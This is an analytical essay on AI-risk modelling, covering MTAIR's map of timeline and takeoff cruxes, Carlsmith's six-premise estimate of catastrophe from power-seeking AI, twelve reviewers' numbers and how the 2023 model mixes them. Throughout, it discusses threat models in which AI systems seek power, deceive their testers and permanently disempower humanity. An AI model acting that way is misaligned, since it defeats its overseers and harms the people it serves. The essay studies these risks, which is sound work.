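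The outcomes, at the bottom right of the map, fall into two groups. In the first, a misaligned system or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, as in the ASI-PATH tree. In the second, nobody dominates but humanity still loses control. AI systems may pursue poor substitutes for what people want until human influence fades, or an economy that depends on influence-seeking AI may collapse irreversibly. Competition could also destroy much of what people value even if every system does what its owner intends. These additions partly address Sotala's complaint about models with a single route to disaster. The team still called this part of the map too binary because it leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which only some HLMI systems are aligned.

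### Analogies and general priors

The timeline part of the model depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI slightly more intelligent once it is near the human level. Nobody can observe this yet, so the team collected evidence from human evolution, machine learning, human history, the history of AI and the human brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has argued that the small size of the human genome suggests a simple design for the brain. If so, the algorithms behind intelligence may be simple too. The economist Robin Hanson looked at citations. If machine learning advanced in sudden leaps, a few breakthrough papers should receive an unusually large share of citations, and a more ordinary pattern would suggest that improvements are hard.

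The model combines such evidence with a naive Bayes classifier. For each claim, someone estimates how much more probable it would be if improvements are easy than if they are hard. Suppose an expert starts at even odds and thinks that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is twice as likely to be uniform if improvements are easy. Learning that it is uniform raises the expert's probability of easy improvements from 50 to 67 per cent.

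This separates the truth of a claim from its relevance. Two experts can agree entirely about the neocortex, but one of them stays at 50 per cent because they think the neocortex is not evidence about machines. They then disagree about the analogy, which more neuroscience will not settle.

The method is called naive because it treats the pieces of evidence as independent once we know which world we are in. If the small genome also had a likelihood ratio of two to one, the first expert's probability would rise to 80 per cent. But a small genome and a uniform neocortex may both reflect the same simplicity of design, in which case the second adds much less.

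The module has three further outputs: whether the difficulty of improvement rises steeply beyond the human level, whether intelligence has a ceiling not far above that level, and whether progress is limited mainly by existing intelligence or by something external, such as slow physical experiments. More general beliefs also matter, such as the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that all intelligence is specialised for particular problems, which would make "more intelligent than humans" a much less useful idea.

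A reader objected to the node about whether machine learning shows easy improvements, because people could give opposite answers there and still both expect a fast takeoff. Some think the key insight has already come and today's methods need only more scale, while others think today's methods are a dead end but one future insight will transform the field. The team mostly agreed and pointed to a later part of the model that deals with breakthroughs.

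### Hardware

The hardware module estimates how much computing power an HLMI project could buy each year by dividing its potential budget by the price of computation. The price falls until the roughly exponential improvement of conventional silicon chips (called Moore's law here) ends. After that, new kinds of chips may keep improving at a different rate, with some chance each year that the improvement stops. Physics also sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information, which limits improvement unless engineers learn to build computers that avoid erasing it.

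The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021. It may grow rapidly for some years, and after that it normally grows at the same rate as the world economy. A race between companies would raise it to about the level of technology firms' research budgets, and a government project on the scale of the Apollo programme would raise it to about 1 per cent of the richest country's GDP.

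In the comments on this module's post, a team member doubted that anyone's forecast depended on the year in which Moore's law ends. The reply was that the year could matter to people who expect improvement to continue afterwards at less than a fifth of its earlier pace. The arithmetic supports the reply. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows 256-fold in twenty years, but at a fifth of that pace it only triples. Neither side had data on whether many forecasters hold this view.

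### Paths to HLMI

The most detailed forecast considers seven routes to HLMI. They are simulated evolution, current deep learning with ordinary improvements, hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods, approaches based on cognitive science, emulation of a whole brain, systems built from brain-like components, and a category for everything else. A route generally succeeds when both its hardware and its software are ready, and HLMI arrives when the earliest route succeeds:

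HLMI date = min over routes of max(hardware date, software date)

Because the date estimates contain errors, taking the earliest of several dates tends to give a result that is too early, and waiting for the last of several requirements tends to give one that is too late. The team did not know which bias was larger and corrected for neither.

The model bases its hardware requirement on five "anchors", which are rough estimates of how much computation it takes to train an HLMI. Four come, with small changes, from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. The human lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 86 billion neurons by the computation each performs in a year and by 18 years of growing up, then adds a factor for what evolution has already provided at birth. The evolutionary anchor, which is vastly larger, covers the activity of all nervous systems from the first neurons to humans and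 the computation needed to simulate their surroundings, then allows for engineers being more efficient than natural selection. Two more anchors estimate the size of the required system, one from the human genome and the other from the brain's computing power. The fifth extrapolates the performance of existing deep learning systems on benchmarks.

Three of these anchors also depend on how the computation needed for training grows with the length of the tasks an AI must learn. A 1,000-page book may take a hundred times as long to write as a 10-page one, but learning to write it presumably does not take a hundred times as much training. If training computation grows more slowly than task length, HLMI could need far less of it. The team had a node for whether the two grow in proportion, but did not yet know how to model the case where they don't.

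The availability of suitable software and data depends largely on the "hard paths hypothesis", which holds that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence. The hypothesis would gain support if evolution had to pass some very improbable step between the first neurons and humans, or if intelligence can develop only in a body that acts in the world. If the hypothesis is true, a project could have all the computation it needed and still lack suitable training data.

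The team knew much less about other routes. Its model of hybrid systems contains little more than two considerations. Easy improvements make the required software more likely, while the past success of simple methods that use a lot of computation makes it less likely. For the catch-all category, the team counted six known routes in the 65 years since the field of AI began. This suggests a chance of about 9 per cent a year that someone invents another, whether or not it works.

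### Precedents and trends

Two other forecasts ignore the technical routes. One, which adapts a method of Tom Davidson's, asks how long comparable developments took. The team illustrated it with three ambitious scientific projects: nuclear energy, which took about 8 years, the internet, which took about 30, and a cure for cancer, which researchers had sought for about 50 years without success. That makes two successes in 88 years of effort, or 2.3 per cent a year. The chance of HLMI in a given year, if it has not arrived earlier, is then

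P = 1 / (Y + m)

where Y is the number of years people have already tried, and m reflects the precedents. The modeller chooses m so that the cumulative chance reaches 50 per cent after the period the precedents suggest, here about 44 years. Counting from 1956, Y was 66 in 2022, which gives 1/110, or 0.9 per cent for that year.

The alternative precedents, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, suggest a starting rate of about 0.7 per cent a year and an m of 143 when measured in doublings of the world economy. The count then starts in 1840, after the Industrial Revolution, and the chance of HLMI in 2022 is 0.3 per cent. Extending both calculations to the end of 2050 gives a 21 per cent chance of HLMI based on the scientific projects and 8 per cent based on the two revolutions.

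Which projects belong on the first list is open to dispute, but the choice may matter less than it seems. Removing the cure for cancer from it more than doubles the starting rate, to 5.3 per cent a year, but raises the chance by 2050 only from 21 to 26 per cent, because by 2022 the decades of unsuccessful work on AI had offset much of the difference between the lists.

The other forecast extrapolates the automation of work, or the progress of AI's subfields towards human performance. The second approach requires choosing how many subfields must reach the human level. If all of them must, the date depends on the subfield expected to take longest, but if only half must, the forecast may count something as HLMI that is not general at all.

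Both forecasts have a second version that measures progress against computing power instead of years, for people who think better hardware is the main cause of better algorithms. In that version, a levelling-off in computing power could delay HLMI for a very long time.

The model then weights and combines the three forecasts. It may also reduce the probability of very early dates, on the argument that if HLMI were close, AI would already be causing more disruption. This argument is weaker for someone who expects a sudden breakthrough.

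### Where short and long timelines part

The same questions can be put to people who expect HLMI soon and to people who expect it late.

| Question | Answer favouring an early date | Answer favouring a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Are improvements easy near the human level? | Yes | No |
| What happens after Moore's law ends? | New chips keep up the pace | Progress slows sharply or stops |
| How large will budgets become? | A race or a state project raises them | They grow with the economy |
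| Which anchor deserves most weight? | A human lifetime | Evolution |
| Are suitable training environments rare? | No | Yes |
| How does training cost grow with task length? | Less than proportionally | In proportion |
| Which precedents are relevant? | Ambitious scientific projects | Two economic revolutions |
| How many subfields must reach human level? | About half | All |
| Would HLMI cause visible disruption before it arrived? | Not necessarily | Yes |

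The team described two typical views of deep learning in these terms. Someone who expects HLMI soon after computers match the brain would put most weight on the human lifetime anchor and reject the hard paths hypothesis. Someone who thinks deep learning cannot lead to HLMI might accept the hard paths hypothesis, or might think that evolution was extraordinarily lucky and that even its vast amount of computation would normally not be enough.

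A survey would record the same late date for both kinds of sceptic. Yet a rich new source of training data should impress the sceptic who believes in hard paths but have little effect on the one who believes in luck. Here the map, even without numbers, adds to a survey by showing which evidence should matter to each person.

Some questions also appear in several places in the map. Easy improvements make several of the routes look shorter, and hardware-driven progress affects all three forecasts, so a disagreement about either could look like many separate disagreements about dates.

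### Three views of takeoff

The team came closest to comparing named people in the takeoff module. Martin and Eth summarised their understanding of the published views of Yudkowsky, Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and added a generic sceptic. An intelligence explosion here means AI speeding up AI research until the curve of progress is almost vertical. A discontinuity is a sudden jump around HLMI that does not come from such self-improvement.

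| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around HLMI? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Many comparable HLMI systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

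Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that an intelligence explosion will come but disagree about the jump. The team traced this disagreement to how hard it is to improve AI near the human level. It interpreted Christiano's doubt that a few insights will be decisive as a belief that such improvements are hard. It also noted that Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows a massive gain in capability under constant selection for intelligence, while Christiano denies this.

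This diagnosis is plausible and much more specific than "they disagree about takeoff". But it is the team's reading of the experts' work, just as Baum and colleagues' figures were a reading of Bostrom and Goertzel, and here there are no numbers to swap. The table also gives no dates, so a person's column does not show when they expect HLMI.

### One chain from agency to catastrophe

In its introduction, the team traced a chain through the map to show how the debates connect. Whether HLMI is agent-like affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could succeed affects how fast takeoff can be, and takeoff speed affects the chance of catastrophe.

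The detailed modules do not quite contain this chain. The team was still working on the module about agent-like HLMI and left it out of the posts. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an intelligence explosion through software requires that HLMI exists, that improvements do not become steeply harder, that intelligence has no ceiling just above the human level, and that existing intelligence is the main constraint on progress. None of these conditions requires HLMI to be an agent, so human researchers using it as a tool could presumably start the same explosion. Agency appears later, as one reason HLMI might seek influence over people and resources.

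The links from the explosion onwards are clearer. Rapid progress leaves less time to notice and correct misbehaviour, and it widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals. The team considered a deliberately demanding test of dominance, in which a project outgrows the rest of the world economy. A project that starts at 0.1 per cent of world output, while everyone else does not grow, needs about ten doublings to reach half. If it doubles every month, this takes ten months and a two-year lead would be enough, but if it doubles every year, this takes a decade and rivals have time to catch up. The team thought a much smaller share might be enough in practice, since people have taken over countries and companies through manipulation or debt without first owning most of the resources.

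The chain ends in an AND condition, so catastrophe by this route requires that the leading project both gains a decisive advantage and is misaligned. The misalignment can be technical, which requires that nobody aligned HLMI in advance and that correcting it along the way fails. It can also lie in the people who run the project.

The expected date of HLMI affects this chain in conflicting ways. An early date leaves safety researchers less time. It also suggests that few breakthroughs remain, which makes the last one a bigger step and a sudden jump more likely. But if software delays HLMI, a late date gives the world more time to accumulate hardware, which the first HLMI could use to copy itself or run faster. Barrett and Baum had raised a similar concern about late arrival. MTAIR's diagram can represent all these effects, but without numbers it cannot show whether people with short timelines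 should be more worried than people with long ones.

### The plan for experts' numbers

In the second phase, the team meant to add data and experts' probabilities to the model and then run it as a Monte Carlo simulation. In such a simulation, the computer draws a value for every uncertain input, works out the consequences, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that end in a given outcome is the estimated probability of that outcome. The team built a dashboard to let users replace the experts' numbers with their own.

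In the timeline part, only the forecast based on technical routes yields a kind of HLMI as well as a date. When a simulation run used another forecast, later modules would lack an input they needed. The team had not solved this problem and asked readers for suggestions.

The simulation could use a weighted average of experts' opinions or the opinions of only some experts. Swapping nodes would require a separate run for each expert.

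The team decided to ask about concepts before asking for probabilities, because experts may understand "HLMI" differently or reject the concept altogether. Researchers also disagree about the exact meaning of "mesa-optimizer", the usual name for the learned optimisers in Cottier's module. Those who do not already worry about mesa-optimizers may be unable to answer questions about them, so a survey could overrepresent researchers who do worry.

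For this conceptual stage, the team borrowed pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. The expert receives cards with terms from AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful, adding missing terms and duplicating cards that belong in several groups. Meanwhile, an interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other people would agree. The team planned to compare groupings across experts to find conflicting views of the field, but had not worked out how to summarise the groupings except through long qualitative discussion.

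Choosing the experts was also difficult because the relevant expertise varied by question, from evolutionary biology for human evolution to safety research for the meaning of a safety term. The people at the forefront of a field often know the most about it but have the least time. They may also be better at building useful models than at forecasting, where generalists with a good record can have the advantage. The team was interested in combining field experts with these generalists.

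The project also aimed to include "meta-uncertainties", a term it used more broadly than for a probability distribution over a probability. These cover the general unreliability of long-range forecasts, possible mistakes in the model's structure, badly chosen precedents, biases, and unknown unknowns. Someone who distrusts long-range forecasting could discount all of the model's conclusions for that reason.

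### What became of the plan

When the team published its elicitation plan, it had tried the methods only on its own members. No results from outside experts on the full model seem to have appeared since. The 2022 report describes an initial implementation that can incorporate probabilities. Englander and others, including two executives of the company that makes the Analytica software, later tried to quantify parts of the analysis, according to Analytica's case study. The quantitative model of 2023 was narrower and used Joseph Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers' numbers.

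The team also meant the posts to elicit views, and invited readers to point out missing cruxes. The response was modest, with Manheim's index on the AI Alignment Forum showing 26 comments on the eight posts, including some replies by the team. Four of the posts had no comments. One reader called the series underrated and suggested that its length and density had put people off.

The team had hoped to release the model files publicly or at least on request. A member later said the model was available privately, but the team does not seem to have released it publicly. Outsiders could therefore study the diagrams and explanations but could not freely run the model or check its calculations. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a later project, AMTAIR, that tried to automate this kind of modelling with language models.

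### Candidate cruxes without a ranking

MTAIR identified many candidate cruxes and showed how they bear on one another, but it did not measure which matter most. Without probabilities on the arrows, the map cannot show how much changing one's mind about a claim would change the conclusion. Counting arrows does not solve this, because a node with ten outgoing arrows may have less influence on the conclusion than a node with one.

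The best candidate for the main source of disagreement is probably how hard it is to improve AI near and beyond the human level. This affects the routes to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the chance of a sudden jump and the speed of takeoff. The MTAIR team concluded from its reading that many accounts of takeoff depend on it more than on anything else. That conclusion is based on published arguments, and without experts' own estimates, nobody can tell whether the same question divides them in practice.

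Definitions are a further obstacle. Martin and Eth treated intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one scale, and noted that this causes problems. A language model might improve from 99 to 99.9 per cent on some test, in line with the existing trend, and so become able to plan a year ahead instead of a day. Two experts who both expected this could give opposite answers about whether there will be a discontinuity. "Fundamental breakthrough" also had no settled definition, although the number of breakthroughs remaining helps determine whether a discontinuity occurs.

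The team thought that the conceptual model might be more valuable than any estimates. Long-range forecasts about AI are very unreliable, and the answers to many of the questions will not be known for a long time. A map can still help people see whether they disagree about a fact, a definition or the relevance of an analogy. The team said it aimed to understand such debates rather than settle them, and it admitted that the conceptual interviews might be uninformative.

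The comments on the posts give this case some support, though they are few. One reader objected that the discussion of brain-based routes had missed an important possibility, training neural networks to imitate recorded brain activity. A team member first put it under "other methods", then conceded that the model was poor at handling approaches that fall between two routes.

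## Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers' numbers (2021 to 2023)

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses control to power-seeking AI by 2070. He made a short argument in six steps and gave each step a probability, which MTAIR's large map, drawn around the same time, did not do. Twelve reviewers then published their own estimates, most of them for the same six steps. These figures came from the people who held the views, whereas those for Bostrom and Goertzel had come from other people's readings of their work.

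### The argument and its author's estimates

Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

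Each premise is conditional on all the earlier ones:

1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65 per cent.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 per cent.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 per cent.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars: 65 per cent.
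5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 per cent.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation: 95 per cent.

The probabilities of the six premises multiply to 0.051, or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, but the note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which probabilities he changed.

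Carlsmith thought premise 2 could fail if collections of specialised systems can do the work that seems to need a planning agent. On premise 3, he expected it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would not seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs it received. He found it much harder to judge how difficult it would be to build one that avoids doing so in the situations it actually meets. He noted that a system's behaviour depends on its capabilities and circumstances as well as its objectives, and that ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the system deceives its testers. Premise 4 requires that people have failed to respond adequately to earlier, smaller accidents. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the end of human control.

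Carlsmith was unsure of these estimates. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews from philosophers, AI safety researchers and others. Ten of the twelve reviewers more or less followed the six premises. The table below gives their answers and Carlsmith's in per cent. The last column is each person's overall probability, which need not equal the product of the premise probabilities.

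| Reviewer | 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
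| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, rearranged the argument and gave the highest total of all, at least 77 per cent. He gave 85 per cent for premise 1, 95 per cent for a claim similar to premise 3 but not conditional on strong incentives, and 95 per cent for catastrophe if people deploy such systems. The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, gave mostly upper and lower limits, skipped premise 3 and put the total below 0.001 per cent.

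The reviewers' answers are probably not fully independent of Carlsmith's, because the report they were reviewing already contained his numbers. Four of the ten gave exactly his 80 per cent for incentives, and Leopold Aschenbrenner repeated his figures for three premises in a row. Rohin Shah's estimate in the Alignment Newsletter was more independent, because he filled in the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3 per cent, which he raised to about 4 per cent after deciding that he had been too low on premise 4. He attributed most of the remaining difference from Carlsmith to his own greater optimism about remedies.

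### Which premises divide the reviewers

As with the ASI-PATH tree, the total is a product, so ratios between answers matter more than differences in percentage points. The standard deviation of the answers' logarithms is therefore the natural measure of spread. A value of 0.69 means that a typical reviewer's answer differs from the geometric average by about a factor of two.

| Premise | Range of answers (%) | Log spread, ten reviewers | Log spread without Thorstad | Share of the differences in totals |
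|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 10–90 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 2. Incentives | 20–90 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 2% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 0.1–80 | 2.03 | 0.56 | 25% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 10–95 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 17% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5–95 | 1.57 | 0.53 | 25% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 50–98 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 11% |

The ten reviewers' answers vary most on alignment difficulty (premise 3), then on disempowerment (premise 5), with the timeline premise and high-impact failures tied for third. But this ranking depends heavily on David Thorstad, a philosopher whose answers to premises 3 and 5 are far below anyone else's. Without him, answers vary most on the timeline premise, followed closely by high-impact failures.

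The last column shows how much of the variation in the logarithm of reviewers' totals each premise accounts for, allowing for correlations between their answers. It covers the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who answered all six questions. Disempowerment and alignment difficulty account for slightly more than timelines because reviewers who gave a low probability for one of the two often gave a low probability for the other, so the effects add up. No premise accounts for more than about a quarter of the variation. With eight reviewers, a difference between 20 and 25 per cent means little, but the figures are evidence against the idea that disagreement over one premise explains most of the dispute.

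Swapping nodes between two people gives sharper results. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith differ on only three premises, and their totals differ by a factor of 9.9. This is the product of 2.6 for timelines, 2 for disempowerment and 1.9 for whether disempowerment would be catastrophic, so timelines account for 42 per cent of the gap on a log scale. Aschenbrenner's reason for his low figure on premise 6 is unusual. He suggests that the values of uncorrected AI systems might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's and Ben Garfinkel's totals differ by a factor of about 107. Alignment difficulty accounts for 34 per cent of that gap, disempowerment for 25 and timelines for 20.

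In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. Their combined answers were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent, giving an overall probability of 1 per cent. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, including the one about timelines, and much lower probabilities to the last three. Persuading them to adopt his figure for when APS systems will become feasible would have lowered their estimate of the risk, so a debate about timelines would not have narrowed the disagreement.

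### A timeline with only one date

The total is proportional to the probability given to premise 1. With Carlsmith's other numbers, David Wallace's 10 per cent would give a total of 0.8 per cent, and Anonymous 1's 90 per cent would give 7.1 per cent. Even certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would give only 7.9 per cent. Carlsmith took his own 65 per cent from other investigations at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion rather than arguing for it in the report, and he encouraged readers to substitute their own forecasts.

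Using 2070 as the only cut-off date hides much of the disagreement about timelines. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave almost the same answer, 77 and 75 per cent, but Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, and someone who expected APS systems around 2055 could also have answered 75. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Kokotajlo put the chance of such systems by 2030 at 50 per cent and worked out that Carlsmith's estimate was 20 per cent. Those estimates differ by a factor of 2.5, while their answers for 2070 differ by a factor of only 1.2. Kokotajlo thought the difference mattered little in practice. Carlsmith replied that it might matter a good deal, especially to someone who thinks an early arrival is more dangerous.

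Carlsmith's later premises assume that APS systems arrive by 2070 but don't specify when, so a reviewer has to average over early and late arrivals mentally. When discussing alignment, he remarked that fifty years is a long time to make progress. An earlier arrival would presumably change the later probabilities too, as in the ASI-PATH tree, and replacing only the probability for premise 1 would miss this.

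Kokotajlo and Carlsmith learned more about their timeline dispute by talking, outside the model, than by comparing their percentages for 2070. They first suspected that they disagreed about whether language models would keep improving predictably as developers trained them with more computation, but both expected this, at least for the next few tenfold increases. They instead disagreed about whether the improvement would produce better scores on tests of text prediction and multiple-choice questions, or systems that plan and understand their strategic situation.

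In the same discussion, Garfinkel and Carlsmith found that they defined planning differently. Garfinkel used the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo uses a search procedure to simulate future moves, and it can improve a decision by searching for longer. Without the search, it produces a move in one pass, and Garfinkel doubted that this counts as planning. Carlsmith used a looser definition, in which a network plans if something like a simulation inside it helps determine the output. Their probabilities for systems that plan therefore referred to somewhat different events.

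The superforecasters' answers suggest that the definition of an APS system causes wider problems. They gave an 80 per cent chance of APS systems by 2070, but only a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by the same year. These forecasts are consistent if APS systems are much easier to build, but experts don't agree that they are. A 2023 workshop on the premises concluded that the many forecasts of general intelligence do not translate well into forecasts of APS systems.

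### The 2023 Analytica model

MTAIR members turned Carlsmith's argument and the reviews into an interactive model, which they presented in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). The model has about 150 objects and runs in a web browser, so people outside the project could run one of its models for the first time. Users set six sliders, one for each premise, and see the resulting probability of catastrophe next to Carlsmith's and the reviewers'.

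The team hoped such a model would help opponents talk to each other, and cited a dispute over what to do with retired oil platforms off Santa Barbara. A model there had refocused the argument on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of 22 organisations eventually supported the same plan. Those platforms already existed, whereas none of Carlsmith's six events has a precedent. The team noted that when two experts give very different estimates for one of these events, there is no clear way to judge which is more credible.

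The model leaves the total blank for some reviewers because, as *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains, they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question. These blanks record disagreement about the argument's structure, but they also distort the comparison between reviewers. Soares, the most worried reviewer, is left out because he did not supply all six numbers that the calculation needs.

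To represent the spread of opinion, the team treated the reviewers' answers to each question as a sample from a wider population of experts and fitted a logit-normal distribution to each sample. This means converting each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and assuming that the log-odds follow a bell curve. The conversion keeps all simulated answers between 0 and 1. The curve is centred on the median answer, and its width matches the spread of the reviewers' log-odds.

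The fitted curve for timelines is almost flat, so under the model an expert is about as likely to answer 10 per cent as 50 or 90. For the last premise, the curve is concentrated near 1, indicating that experts nearly agree that permanent disempowerment would be catastrophic.

The model can also use the spread of the reviewers' answers as the uncertainty around one person's answers. This mixes the two kinds of meta-uncertainty, disagreement among experts and one expert's doubt. Thorstad's answer of 0.1 per cent on alignment makes the curve for premise 3 very wide, but it's not obvious why it should make Neel Nanda, who answered 70 per cent, less sure of his own answer.

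The six premises are an "inside view", an estimate built up from the causes of an event. The model also includes several "outside views", which judge the prediction by the record of similar ones. Comparing AI to a new species displacing an old one suggests high risk. Past predictions of human extinction and of transformative technologies suggest caution, because many were wrong. The team also discussed "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to forget that people react to warnings. Visitors decide how much risk these considerations imply and how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's argument. They can also weight individual reviewers. Participants in the 2023 workshop recommended weighting the inside and outside views equally, which would give the outside view more weight than it had by default.

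These weights can represent a disagreement that the premises cannot, where someone finds no fault with any particular step but still distrusts long arguments about unprecedented events. But the outside views enter the calculation as plain ratings, and the considerations behind them appear in the diagram only as notes. Two people who disagree here can therefore see that one of them trusts such arguments less, but they learn little about why.

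### Why the reviewers' median is neither 9 nor 1 per cent

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the reviewers' median as 9.15 per cent, but according to the fitted distribution, half of experts would put the probability below 1 per cent. The table of reviewers' answers supports neither figure. The middle two of the twelve reviewers' own overall estimates are 2 and 3.5 per cent, so the median is just under 3 per cent.

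The 9.15 per cent seems to be the result for an imaginary reviewer who gives the median answer to every question, an option the model includes. Without Soares, the second anonymous reviewer and Ben Levinstein, whose review appeared only in July 2023, the median answers are 65, 80, 50, 63, 64 and 87.5 per cent. These multiply to 9.17 per cent, very close to the published figure. Hardly any real person gives the median answer to all six questions, and anyone far below the median on even one of them gets a much lower result.

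The fall from 9 to 1 per cent comes from combining wide distributions as if they were independent. The model draws each answer separately, so a simulated expert can easily combine Kokotajlo's view of alignment with Thorstad's view of disempowerment. Lowering one probability from 0.5 can divide the total by a hundred, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for that, because raising a probability from 0.5 can at most double the total. If a single level of pessimism determined all six of a person's answers, the person in the middle on one question would be in the middle on all of them, and the median total would stay at about 9 per cent however much people differed.

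Independence has such a large effect only because the fitted curves are wide, and much of that width comes from Thorstad's estimates. Among the nine reviewers behind the 9.17 per cent figure, the variance of the log-odds for premise 3 is 6.7, but it falls to 1.2 without Thorstad.

Real pessimists may or may not be pessimistic about every premise, and this affects the combined estimate. Suppose one reviewer gives each of two premises a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1. The products of their answers are 0.81 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.41. Averaging the answers to each premise first gives 0.5 for both and a product of 0.25. Random mixing adds two experts who do not exist, each with one answer of 0.9, one of 0.1, and a product of 0.09.

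The same thing happens with the nine reviewers who answered all six questions. The mean of their products is 11.2 per cent, but the product of their mean answers is 5.6 per cent, so treating the answers as independent halves the average risk. Reviewers who are more worried than average about one premise tend to be more worried about others. There are exceptions, such as Anonymous 1, who gave 90 per cent for timelines and disempowerment but 10 per cent for high-impact failures.

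The fitted distribution is least accurate at its upper end. It implies that about 5 per cent of experts would put the risk above 27 per cent, but three of the twelve reviewers did so.

The team acknowledged that it had modelled the premises as independent and that the true correlations were probably not zero. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying one person's answers is correct even if the events depend on each other. The error arises only when someone mixes different people's answers.

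### "Dissolving" AI risk

Froolow (2022), a pseudonymous health economist, drew a much stronger conclusion from such mixing. The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* put the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6 per cent and argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

Froolow's 1.6 per cent comes from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, and not from Carlsmith's reviewers. Froolow asked them to assume that someone invents AGI. Their average answers to an adapted set of six premises multiply to 18.7 per cent, and their average direct estimate of the risk was 23.2 per cent. Because the 1.6 per cent is conditional on AGI being invented, it should not be compared with Carlsmith's 5 per cent, which includes a 35 per cent chance that nobody can build APS systems in time.

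Froolow borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. The procedure picks one survey answer at random for each premise, multiplies the six, and repeats this 5,000 times. Most products are small. For example, four answers of 60 per cent, one of 10 per cent and one of 100 per cent give a product of 1.3 per cent. About half of the simulated results were below 3 per cent, and about a twentieth were at 50 per cent or more. The 1.6 per cent is their geometric mean, an average that gives great weight to very low values.

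The geometric mean is the wrong average for the chance of an event. Suppose the risk is either 1 per cent or 25 per cent, and we find the two equally credible. The geometric mean is 5 per cent, but the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 13 per cent. In a large number of civilisations, half facing each risk, 13 per cent would be destroyed.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes this reply with a short formula. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

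E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, is zero if the two are independent. In that case more uncertainty about x and y leaves the mean of their product unchanged as long as their own means stay the same. When the team widened the distributions around Carlsmith's six estimates, the median total fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, but the mean hardly moved. It dipped slightly because the team held each premise's median constant instead of its mean.

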